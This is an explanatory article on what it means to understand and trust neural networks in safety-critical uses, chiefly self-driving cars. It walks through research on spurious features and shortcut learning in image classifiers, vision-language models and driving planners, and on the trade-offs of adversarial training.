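# Understanding neural networks and trusting them in safety-critical uses such as self-driving cars

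## What does it mean to understand a neural network, and what does it mean to trust one?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers learned in training, whereas an ordinary program follows rules a programmer wrote. Neural networks recognise objects in photographs, help to read medical scans and steer cars, some of which now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Engineers can print out every number in such a network and still be unable to say why it braked at one moment and not at another. People disagree about how much this matters when a mistake can injure or kill. Some think nobody should trust a network in these uses until people can check what it relies on, while others think a good enough record of results is enough. Part of the disagreement comes from people using "understand" and "trust" in different senses.

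### How a network learns

A neural network has a simple basic design, which Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) describes for lay readers. Small computing units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in raw data such as the pixels of an image, and each later layer works on the output of the one before. A unit multiplies each of its inputs x₁ to xₙ by a weight, w₁ to wₙ, adds up the results and a fixed offset b, and passes the sum on if it is above zero. Its output is therefore max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The last layer gives the answer, such as "cat" or a steering angle.

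Training sets the weights. A training program feeds in an example, compares the network's answer with the right one, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over a great many examples. Nobody specifies what the network should look for. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, puts it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

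In an early self-driving experiment in 1991, Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, drove a Humvee while a network recorded the camera's view and his steering. After a few minutes he would let the network steer. It did well until the Humvee came to a bridge and swerved, and he had to grab the wheel. He later tested the network's responses to many images in the laboratory and found that it had been determining where the road went from the roadside grass, which the bridge didn't have.

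### Features, and why weights do not read as reasons

The grassy verge was a feature, a pattern in the input that a network has learned to detect and use. Features build on one another. For *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying the units of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Its early layers detect edges and curves, and its later layers detect things like wheels and floppy ears. One unit detects cars by combining windows at the top of its field of view with wheels at the bottom. Some of the weights also make sense to a human reader. When the weights that link simple curve detectors to more advanced ones are laid out as a grid, they form the shape of a curve.

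In the layer after the car detector, though, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs. Another unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have nothing relevant in common. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A layer of n units has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. If cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, the network can store both in the same units and a later layer can still tell them apart. Sharing units makes the network harder for people to interpret, because when a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for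 25 possible relations.

A single weight of 0.3 has no meaning that anyone could give as a reason for a decision. If "it braked because of the cyclist" corresponds to anything in the network, it is a pattern across very many weights, each of which also takes part in other patterns. Olah and colleagues believe that patient work can untangle most of this, but they also wrote that they had only scratched the surface of a single image network, and driving networks are harder to understand.

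### Where the networks sit in a self-driving car

The older design divides the work into stages. Perception finds the objects around the car, prediction estimates where each will go, and planning chooses a path. The stages pass along descriptions that people can read, such as "pedestrian, twelve metres ahead, walking left", so an engineer can see which stage made a mistake. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, once had separate networks for pedestrians, other cars and traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the result as "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale. A list of objects also leaves out whatever its designer did not think to include.

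An end-to-end driving model is one network that turns sensor data into a path or driving commands, without separately designed stages. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that use this approach. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said the company liked separate modules because they were much easier to debug, but changed its approach because it found human values very hard to write into code. The difficulty of understanding a single network was already known in 2016, when Karl Iagnemma, the founder of a driverless-taxi company, told MIT Technology Review in *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why* that training one on examples of safe driving yields "a fairly inscrutable function".

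Waymo's current system falls between the two. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes its parts. One combines camera, lidar and radar data to detect and locate objects. Another, a model that handles both images and language, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. A third predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. A separate validation layer then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it.

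These labels are somewhat misleading. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov as saying that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, in which error signals run back through every part, and that several modules can be trained together this way. Waymo trains its modules like this. Wayve's diagram of its supposedly single model includes a "safety expert sub-system", and the trade site Teslarati reports that Tesla has built tools to make its network interpretable and testable.

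The middle design lets engineers compare the list of objects with what was really on the road, which is valuable. But Waymo's modules pass each other embeddings, which are long lists of numbers whose format is learned in training, as well as the readable objects. A correct entry for a cyclist therefore does not establish that the planner used it. The validation layer is also partly learned. Waymo argues that "you can't build trust with a black box", and its vice president Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that pure end-to-end systems cannot meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo published no test results for that comparison, and Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends favour the company with the longest head start.

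### Three things "understanding" can mean

Understanding a neural network can mean knowing how it computes, as when Olah and colleagues traced a car detector back to detectors for wheels and windows. It can also mean knowing which features the network relies on, without knowing how the weights produce that reliance, or being able to predict when the network will fail. A person can have any one of these kinds of understanding without the others. For example, Pomerleau could have learned that his Humvee swerved at bridges by driving it over more of them, without learning that the network relied on the grass beside the road.

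Road tests by the robotaxi company Motional and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) showed that a person can correctly predict what a self-driving car will do but be wrong about why. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes CW-Net, a module inserted into the middle of a car's planning network. It turns the network's internal state into labels such as "close to cyclist", and the last part of the planner works from those labels. On a test track the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. The labels indicated that it had not, and the driver became more careful after seeing them. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (2026), the planner had chosen a path that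 would have ended in a collision, and a backup emergency brake had stopped the car.

In a second case, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, even after the team took the cone away. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, reports that the display showed a stopped vehicle where there was none. Removing the cone was an external test that ruled out one explanation, and the label on the display then suggested another. Nobody learned, or needed to learn, how the weights produced the behaviour in either case. The planner was an experimental version with known gaps, which makes such discoveries more likely than they would be in a finished product.

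### What interpretability should deliver

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can work out what a network relies on and predict what it will do. This is one of many definitions, and Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a widely read critique of the field, is about how loosely the word is used. Lipton begins by asking why anyone wants interpretability. People normally judge a model by scoring its predictions on examples held back from training. Anyone who wants more than this score must care about something it doesn't measure, and should specify what that is.

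Lipton lists several things people may want from interpretability. They may want to learn about causes in the world, get information that helps a human decide, check that decisions are fair, or have the model keep working in unfamiliar conditions. They may also want trust, which he thinks explains little until someone defines it. If trust means confidence that a model performs well, then people can trust a sufficiently accurate model without interpreting it. If it means being comfortable with handing over control, then it matters which cases a model gets wrong as well as how many. Someone might reasonably hand over control to a model that errs only where people also err, but keep supervising one with the same error rate that fails on cases people find easy.

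He also divides the methods into transparency and post hoc explanation. Transparency concerns the mechanism, including whether a person could step through the whole calculation, whether each part has an intuitive meaning, and whether the training procedure has known properties. Post hoc methods offer a picture, a sentence or a similar example afterwards, without exposing the mechanism. He observes that humans have none of these kinds of transparency and explain themselves only post hoc, perhaps by a process separate from the one that made the decision. He argues that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in what sense and show evidence for it. Researchers have been slow to do this. Barez and colleagues write that many researchers assume that understanding a model's mechanism makes it safer, and that this assumption remains largely untested.

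### Whose trust, and whose understanding

Warranted trust is reliance that the evidence justifies, whether or not people feel it. It differs from public acceptance, which is people's willingness to ride in a system or allow it on the road, justified or not. An event can change one with little effect on the other. In December 2025, after Waymo cars were involved in a few incidents that killed pets, the company published the account of its architecture described above. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, interpreted this as a new attempt to build trust where safety statistics had not been enough. A description of how the parts fit together may reassure readers, but it doesn't change the crash rate and gives outsiders little to check.

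The people with a stake in the matter also want different things:

| Who | What they want to know | What they can do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Which feature or stage led to the mistake | Change the data or design and test again |
| Investigator | What caused this particular crash | Establish the cause and recommend a remedy |
| Regulator | Whether the evidence supports use on public roads | Permit, restrict or withdraw |
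| Passenger | Whether to get in, and why the car has just stopped | Ride or decline; in a driverless car, little more |
| Other road user | What the car will do in the next few seconds | Cross or wait |

The CW-Net labels helped a safety driver, who could slow down or take over. A robotaxi passenger can do neither, so the labels could help that passenger only if an engineer used them to repair the planner. The cyclist sees no display and never agreed to take part.

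### The two positions

Some people want to understand networks because tests can miss important differences between them. Two networks can give the same answers on every test example while one relies on robust features and the other on shortcuts, and Barez and colleagues stress that nobody can tell them apart by their scores until something goes wrong in use. Image classifiers have often scored well by relying on spurious features, patterns that accompany an object without being part of it. Someone should therefore check that a car that brakes for a cyclist is responding to the cyclist and not to something that often appears alongside. This requires evidence about which features the network relies on, good enough to predict its behaviour in untested situations, but it doesn't require reading every weight. Julie Shah of MIT, a senior author of the CW-Net work, calls systems that people cannot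 predict in this way "a shaky and unsafe foundation".

People who base trust on results argue that crashes are what hurt people, and that crashes can be counted. Waymo reports more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. We accept medicines and human drivers on much the same kind of evidence, and the computer scientist Pierre Baldi told Scientific American that we trust our brains all the time with no idea how they work. Requiring explanations also carries risks. Lipton warns that a system tuned to give people satisfying reasons may produce plausible but false ones, and that insisting on transparency can mean giving up a more accurate model. On this view, a measured failure rate or a guarantee (a proof or statistical bound that holds under stated assumptions) is a better basis for trust, and examining the network's internals is a tool for engineers.

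### Distribution shift

Much of the disagreement is about distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Pomerleau's bridge is a small example. Lipton gives a subtler one, a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. The pattern in the records was real, presumably because hospitals treated patients with asthma more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, those patients might lose the care that had kept them alive, and the model's use would have caused the shift.

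A network's failure rate can rise sharply when the roads change, even if the network stays the same. Suppose a driving network fails on 1 in 10,000 stretches of road with a grass verge and on half of those without one. If 0.1% of the stretches in the test lack a verge, the measured failure rate is 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.5, or about 6 in 10,000. In a city where 10% of stretches lack one, the rate is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5 in 100, which is more than eighty times higher.

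A tester who had reported results separately for the two kinds of road could have forecast the second figure from the first set of tests. Knowing that the network steers by grass gives the tester a reason to separate roads by their verges rather than by the weather or the colour of the car in front, and this is the best argument for finding out what a network relies on. Defenders of outcome evidence can reply that enough driving in enough places will expose the bad roads anyway, and that a maker can restrict the car to an operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is allowed to drive itself). Both replies are persuasive for conditions that are common or easy to list, but less so for rare ones. Waymo concedes that it cannot find every rare case on the road, which is why it also drives tens of billions of simulated miles a week.

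The network can also change while the road stays the same. Waymo continually retrains its driving models on new data. Barez and colleagues point out that once a model's weights have changed, an earlier evaluation describes a model that is no longer running. A long driving record then covers a series of related networks, and how much of it applies to the newest one depends on how much retraining changed the network.

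## How can an image classifier be right for the wrong reasons?

Pomerleau's network steered well on every road that had a grassy verge, but it was following the grass. Image classifiers, the networks that sort photographs into categories, make the same kind of mistake. Most of what researchers know about the problem comes from classifiers, because a photograph is easy to alter and test again. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, define a core feature as one that is always part of the object, such as a cow's head. The grass around the cow is a spurious feature. In their example, a network learned to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most of the cows stood in green pasture, and then failed to recognise cows on sandy beaches.

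The same pattern can be core for one category and spurious for another. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, found a neuron that probably detects mountains, which are core for "valley" and "volcano" but spurious for "ski" and "marmot". An engineer can't stop the network from relying on mountains to identify marmots by deleting this neuron, because the network needs it to identify volcanoes. A spurious feature can also be good evidence. For example, a flame is a fair reason to think a matchstick is there, even when the glare hides the matchstick.

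### Why training rewards the background

The label "cow" doesn't show which part of the picture is the cow, so any pattern that helps predict the label reduces the training error, whether it belongs to the animal or the field.

Suppose that 95% of the cow photos in a collection show grass and 95% of the camel photos show sand, with the backgrounds swapped in the rest. A rule that answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand is right 95% of the time. A rule that uses the animal's shape is right 90% of the time on any background, with errors when the animal is far away or half hidden. On test photos from the same collection, the background rule scores five points higher, so anyone who compares scores will choose it, and training favours it for the same reason.

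If the photos come from somewhere else, and half the animals stand on the other animal's usual background, the background rule's accuracy drops to 50%, no better than a coin toss, while the shape rule's stays at 90%. The background rule's accuracy equals the share of photos that keep their usual background, so it beats the shape rule only when that share is above 90%.

A network can use both cues, but that may not help much. If the two rules make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90, or 14%, of the original photos. The background is right for 9.5 of those 14 percentage points and the shape for the other 4.5. The network therefore scores best on that collection by following the background whenever the two conflict, which leaves the shape with no influence on the answer. Real cues vary in strength, so a very clear cow could outweigh a little sand, but training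 would still favor the background.

The 95% average also doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed. The background rule gets every cow on grass right and every cow on sand wrong, so scoring the two groups separately would reveal it. Separate scores for roads with and without verges would likewise reveal a reliance on verges. With two kinds of animal it is easy to suspect the background, but with a thousand categories of object nobody can list by hand every feature the classifier might be wrongly relying on.

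### Salient ImageNet, step by step

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, or classes, which researchers have long used to train and compare classifiers. Earlier searches for spurious features mostly relied on people to guess the cues in advance and then label them in many pictures. Singla and Feizi used a network to propose the cues and asked people only to judge them.

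Singla and Feizi started from an adversarially trained network, one whose training photos included small alterations designed to make it fail. Neurons in such a network tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise. The layer just before the answer had 2,048 neurons, far too many to inspect for every class, so they selected five per class. They took each neuron's average activity on the photos that the network assigned to the class, multiplied it by the weight linking the neuron to that class, and kept the five neurons with the largest products. Doing this for 232 classes gave 1,160 neuron-class pairs.

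For each pair, crowd workers saw the five photos that activated the neuron most strongly, heatmaps of the pixels that activated it, and versions of the photos altered to exaggerate the pattern. Five workers decided whether the pattern belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority view counted. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs to be spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one spurious pair. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious. Singla and Feizi had picked classes on which networks did especially well or especially badly, but Singla and colleagues later covered all 1,000 classes and found similar proportions, with 630 of 5,000 pairs spurious and 357 classes affected.

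Those counts describe one adversarially trained network, and few people use such networks because they are less accurate. To test ordinary classifiers, Singla and Feizi took, for each pair, the 65 photos of the class that most activated the neuron, and turned each photo's heatmap into a mask marking where the pattern was. They then added random noise to the marked region only. The altered photo is x + σ(z ⊙ m), where x is the original, z is random noise, m is the mask, with values between 0 and 1, σ sets the strength of the noise, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. They used noise instead of blacking out the region because the classifiers had not been trained on photos with black patches and might have failed for that reason alone.

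Weak noise (σ = 0.25) leaves the contents of a photo easy to see, so adding it to the background should hardly affect a classifier that recognises objects by their core features. For some classes, it strongly affected ResNet-50, a standard classifier. ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the unaltered photos of a drake, a male duck. Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, whereas noise on any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 affected classes, noise on at least one spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on at least one core feature.

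Ordinary accuracy did not reveal the problem. ResNet-50 scored above 95% on most of the classes that Singla and Feizi chose to illustrate it. In another comparison, accuracy on clean photos was perfect for both "triumphal arch" and "ostrich". When Singla and Feizi added very heavy noise to the spurious regions, accuracy fell to about 40% for arches and almost to zero for ostriches.

The drake is an extreme case, however. Across all the classes, adding noise to spurious regions reduced the accuracy of four standard classifiers about as much as adding noise to core regions. Singla and Feizi concluded that the classifiers do not distinguish between the two kinds of region. The noise test could equally be not sensitive enough to detect a distinction.

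### The challenge from "Spurious Features Everywhere"

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) raised this objection in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, noting that the noise made no significant difference overall and arguing that it left open the main question of whether the spurious features do any harm. People also use context to become more confident about what they see, and we don't consider that a defect. Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful only if it alone can make the classifier name the class when the object isn't there. Adding noise to the water can show that a classifier struggles to recognise ducks without water, but it cannot show that the classifier would see a duck in a pond that has none.

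Their method also begins with an adversarially trained network, but it examines combinations of neurons, whereas Singla and Feizi examined single neurons. For each class, they applied principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions in which data varies most, to the neurons' contributions to that class. A subgroup within the class tends to appear as one of these directions. For instance, about 15% of the training photos of hummingbirds clearly show a bird feeder, and one direction corresponds to the feeder. The five neurons that Singla and Feizi's procedure selects for hummingbirds mostly respond to similar photos, and none of them detects the feeder.

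Next, for each component, they took a plain grey image and adjusted it to activate that component as strongly as possible. If the result showed a feeder and no bird, and the network still classified it as a hummingbird with high confidence, that was a strong sign of a harmful feature. One researcher inspected ten components for every class in ImageNet, which took about 13 hours, and a colleague checked the ones marked as spurious. The two agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

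Neuhaus and colleagues then searched a collection of nine million ordinary photos for pictures that showed the cue without the object. Four classifiers, three of them ordinary, all labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. They even labelled bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" is one of the classes they had learned. The photos were unedited, so noise or a badly drawn mask can't explain the errors.

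To compare classifiers, the team collected 75 photos for each of 100 spurious features, showing the feature without the object, such as a feeder with no hummingbird. A classifier's score is the chance that it gives the class a higher probability for a real photo of the object than for one of these photos, so a perfect classifier scores 1. ConvNeXt-L, which was right on 84.8% of ordinary ImageNet photos, scored 0.803. In about one pairing out of five, it gave the class at least as high a probability for the photo without the object. The same design scored 0.910 when it was first trained on a larger, more varied version of ImageNet, in which bird feeders and eucalyptus are classes of their own, so the extra training reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

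The photographs are more convincing than the noise, but the scores don't measure how often such errors happen in ordinary use, because Neuhaus and colleagues included a photo only if at least two of the four classifiers already got it wrong. The noise test is still useful, since needing a cue and being fooled by it are separate faults with different consequences on the road. A car that needed a zebra crossing to recognise a pedestrian would miss people who cross elsewhere, while a car that mistook the crossing itself for a pedestrian would brake when nobody was there.

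### A hospital's metal token

Spurious features have caused problems in medicine too. Singla and colleagues describe a network that Zech and colleagues trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and examined in 2018. The network had learned to identify almost perfectly which hospital system a scan came from, using cues such as a metal token that one hospital placed in the picture. It did poorly on scans from hospitals that were not in its training data.

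The token identifies the hospital but shows nothing about the patient's lungs. If one hospital sees many more pneumonia patients than another, a network can use the token to guess the diagnosis, and it will do well on any new scan from the same hospitals. Scans held back for testing don't reveal the fault, because they have the token too. Testing at a different hospital does, and here it revealed the fault without anyone examining the weights. Finding the token explained the failure and gave engineers something to remove.

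### A driver that copies the brake light

Driving adds a difficulty that classifying photographs doesn't have, because a driving network's decisions affect what it sees next. Many driving networks learn by imitation, training on recordings of an expert driver to predict what the expert did at each moment. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine a network whose camera can see both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on and gives little weight to the pedestrian ahead. On the road the light comes on only after the network has braked, so the light can't trigger the braking. An identical network with the dashboard covered up drives well, despite having less information.

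The brake light is an illustration, but the effect has appeared in experiments. De Haan and colleagues trained networks on simple control tasks and Atari games, and gave some of them the expert's previous action as an extra input. An expert who is turning left was usually turning left a moment ago, so copying the previous action predicts the next one well. All the networks predicted the expert's actions in held-out recordings almost perfectly. When they had to act on their own, those with the extra input needed many more training recordings to do as well as the others, or failed completely. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's actions better than the network without it, but played worse.

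De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving simulator based on the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. One network received a record of the car's recent path and an otherwise identical one did not. The network with the record was better at predicting the expert's driving on held-out data, with an error score of 0.834 against 0.989. But it drove much worse, averaging 6.49 collisions against 3.38, and a human had to intervene more than twice as often. The collision counts varied a great deal, so the exact ratio means little, but the network with less information did better on distance, interventions and collisions.

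The brake-light error is harder to detect than the cow error. A large enough image collection will include a cow on sand, but the brake light follows the brake in every recording of the expert. The connection breaks only when the network takes over the driving, because the network's own actions cause the distribution shift. Testing on more recordings of the expert therefore won't reveal the error. Engineers have to let the network drive, at least in a simulator, or change the suspected cue and see what happens.

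### Do today's vision-language models still rely on such cues?

The classifiers in these studies are several years old and learned from a fixed list of labels. Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words, learn from far larger and more varied collections that include pictures of cows on beaches. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that these models still have the problem, but in a milder form.

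*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for cues. For each kind of object, GPT-4 suggested things that often appear nearby, such as a road for a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranked real photos by how clearly they showed each suggested thing. The researchers asked several models whether the object was in the picture, and compared the models' answers for the photos that showed the cue most and least clearly. They repeated this with photos that didn't contain the object, to see how often the cue led a model to report it anyway. A later version of the study includes Qwen3.5, an open model released in February 2026. The results below cover ImageNet and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

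| Model and photos | Finds the object, with cue | Finds the object, without cue | Reports an absent object, with cue | Reports an absent object, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, COCO | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5, ImageNet | 97.0% | 83.3% | 18.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, COCO | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ImageNet | 95.7% | 83.8% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

Even without the cue, Qwen3.5 found the object more than four times out of five, so it clearly uses core features as well. But on COCO it missed 13.6% of objects without the cue, compared with 3.1% with it. These gaps are on the high side because Hosseini and colleagues reported the cue with the largest effect for each class. The photos also differ in other ways. For example, a hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller or darker than one on a street. But the team found that the gaps were larger than random sorting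 of the photos would produce. They caution against using the figures to rank models, so we can't tell from the table whether newer models are improving.

Other researchers have removed the object and left its surroundings in place. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), an unmodified model reported the missing object 56% to 65% of the time across three sets of such pictures. Further training to unlearn the association reduced this to between 12% and 23%. The starting rates are far higher than any in the table, possibly in part because of the editing. When Hosseini and colleagues deleted the part of the input that contained the object, three older models still reported it in roughly a third to a half of the pictures that had the usual cue. Edited pictures are unlike anything in the models' training data, so the rates for unedited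 photos are a better guide to ordinary use.

A third test focuses on the cues that lower accuracy most. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) began with 55,911 questions about pictures, of which GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then picked out those of its errors that a misleading cue might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine, and the model answers that it is raining. For each accepted error, the team generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without. They kept the 124 cues that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three leading models by 30 percentage points or more.

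They then tested 15 models. OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 85.5% of ordinary questions from the same sources, but only 50.0% of the questions about generated pictures that contained a misleading cue, where random guessing would have scored 40.7%. On the original photographs behind the 124 cues, every model did worse than guessing, as you would expect if the cue led them to a particular wrong answer. GPT-4o's result on those photographs is partly circular, because it had already got them wrong.

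Because the cases were selected, these figures indicate how badly cues can mislead a model but are a poor guide to how often this happens. The 194 accepted cases are less than 2% of GPT-4o's errors, although GPT-4o's own screening may have discarded many others. The newest models tested, o3 and o4-mini, are well over a year old. Simple instructions help only partly at best. Yang and colleagues raised GPT-4o's score on the generated pictures from 42.9% to 58.1% by telling it to watch for misleading features. Hosseini and colleagues found that even naming the strongest cue in the prompt did little to close the gap.

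### Shortcuts in driving models and driving tests

Some developers, including Waymo, now use vision-language models to interpret road scenes. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) tested a range of these models on 1,261 questions about driving, then replaced the pictures with black ones. Many of the models scored about as well as before. Cars in most driving scenes are going straight ahead, so a model can often give a plausible answer without seeing anything. The grading also contributed, because a GPT model marked the answers and gave credit for plausibility. Human participants, by contrast, were much less accurate with degraded pictures.

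Networks that plan a car's path have a similar problem with their tests. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced the camera images used by DrivoR, an end-to-end planner, with stored information from earlier drives past the same spot. This information could reveal the layout of the road but not the current cars, pedestrians or traffic signals. The planner also received its own speed, acceleration and navigation command. On NAVSIM, a widely used driving benchmark, DrivoR scored 93.7 with camera images and 91.1 with the stored information. A human driver scores 94.8.

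Löwens and colleagues at Bosch and the University of Lübeck examined how a planner could avoid collisions with cars it couldn't see. NAVSIM scores only the next four seconds of driving. If the car is already slowing down at the start, the planner can treat this as a sign that there is something to slow down for and keep braking. The version without cameras also drove more cautiously where traffic was usually dense, so it made less progress and had fewer chances to hit anything. The score fell to 72.9 without cameras or memories, so the camera-free version got much of its score from the stored road layout.

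DrivoR may respond to traffic when it has its cameras, but a high NAVSIM score is weak evidence that it does, just as a high score on photos of cows in fields is weak evidence that a classifier recognises cows. Driving from memory lowered scores much more on Bench2Drive and RealEngine, where the planner's actions change what happens next and the scenarios are more demanding. This is a good reason to prefer tests in which the network really drives, though even those may not show what it relies on. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (November 2026) describes shortcut learning as an open challenge for end-to-end driving. It notes that planners with a language model do better in such tests, but that standard driving scores cannot show whether better reasoning is the cause.

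A more direct approach is to remove road users one at a time and see whether the planned path changes. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with SparseDrive, a planner that keeps an internal entry for each object it detects. They deleted each entry and measured how far the plan moved. Separately, they used each object's position, speed and type to calculate whether it could affect the car. A parked vehicle well off the car's path could not, for example, unlike one ahead in the same lane. If deleting an irrelevant object shifts the plan, the planner was relying on something spurious.

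Relevant road users influenced SparseDrive's plan 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones on average, which is reassuring. In some frames, though, the most influential irrelevant object moved the plan as far as a relevant one. When Guo and colleagues suppressed the irrelevant objects, the usual measures of planning error changed by less than 0.1 metres, so an engineer who watched only those measures would not have noticed the difference.

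The audit depends on a disputable formula for relevance. The formula gives a very low value to anything stationary and out of the car's path, but a careful driver might well slow down for a child standing still on the pavement. Some of the influence that Guo and colleagues count as spurious could therefore be sensible caution. DrivoR and SparseDrive are also research planners, and a commercial car may have more sensors, far more training data and, in Waymo's case, a separate layer that can block a bad path. But the audit requires no retraining, so a carmaker could run it on a planner already in use, if the planner keeps separate entries for the objects around the car.

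## Do models that rely on object parts fail less often?

If a classifier fails to recognize cows on beaches because it relies on grass, training it to rely on heads and legs should help. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this, and their results test the wider claim that networks with understandable features are more reliable.

A network can use parts without showing that it does. A cow classifier might respond only to the animal, yet output only the word "cow" and a score. Another classifier might display "horns" and "hooves" next to its answer, which a person can compare with the picture. The display makes the network easier to check but not more accurate, and the check is reliable only to the extent that those words match what the network responds to.

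### Training against small attacks

Singla and Feizi began their search with adversarially trained networks, as did Neuhaus and colleagues. The neurons in these networks are easier for people to interpret. In adversarial training, a program takes each training photo x, finds the small change δ that increases the network's error the most, and trains the network on x + δ. The goal is to find the weights that minimise the average of max ℓ(f(x + δ), y), where f(x + δ) is the network's answer, y is the right one, ℓ measures the error, and the maximum covers every δ up to a size limit ε. The size of δ can be measured by the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, or by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel.

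Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argued that training a network to resist adversarial attacks can make it rely less on core features. Many researchers had believed that these attacks work by manipulating spurious features, which would mean that the training makes a network rely more on core ones.

Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature nearly always have the same value, and the network's score is a weighted sum of the two. If the network puts a weight of 1 on the core feature and ignores the other, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can move the score by ε. If it puts a weight of ½ on each, the score on ordinary photos stays the same, but the attacker has to spread the budget over two features and can move the score by only √(¼ + ¼) × ε, or about 0.71ε. Using the spurious feature therefore makes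 the network harder to attack, but half the score disappears or changes sign when the background changes.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can change both features by ε at once, so splitting the weight between them doesn't make the model more robust. Using the spurious feature helps only if its values are larger than the core feature's. If they are three times as large, a weight of ⅓ on the spurious feature gives the same score as a weight of 1 on the core feature, and the attacker can move the score by only ε/3.

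Moayeri and colleagues then compared 20 adversarially trained networks, ten using the ℓ2 norm and ten using ℓ∞, with ordinary networks of the same design. One test pasted objects onto backgrounds from other photos, either of the same class or chosen at random. Nine of the ℓ2 networks and five of the ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy than the ordinary ones when the backgrounds were random instead of from the same class. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, while one with strong ℓ2 training lost 18.9%. The results were similar on Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of the training images show land birds on land and water birds on water. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ℓ∞ networks had a larger accuracy gap than ordinary networks between birds on the expected background and birds on the other one.

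The noise tests on Salient ImageNet support the same conclusion. Singla and colleagues measured how much more a network's accuracy fell with noise on the object than with noise around it, then divided this difference by the largest one possible for a network equally resistant to noise. Adversarial training lowered this ratio from 0.44 to 0.38 in ResNets. Adversarially trained networks, whose neurons people find easiest to recognise, therefore tend to rely more on the background.

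Adversarial training helps with some shifts. In a comparison in *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 6.9% to 12.5% on photos repainted in the style of artworks, but lowered it from 6.9% to 5.3% on difficult, unedited photos. It also reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary photos.

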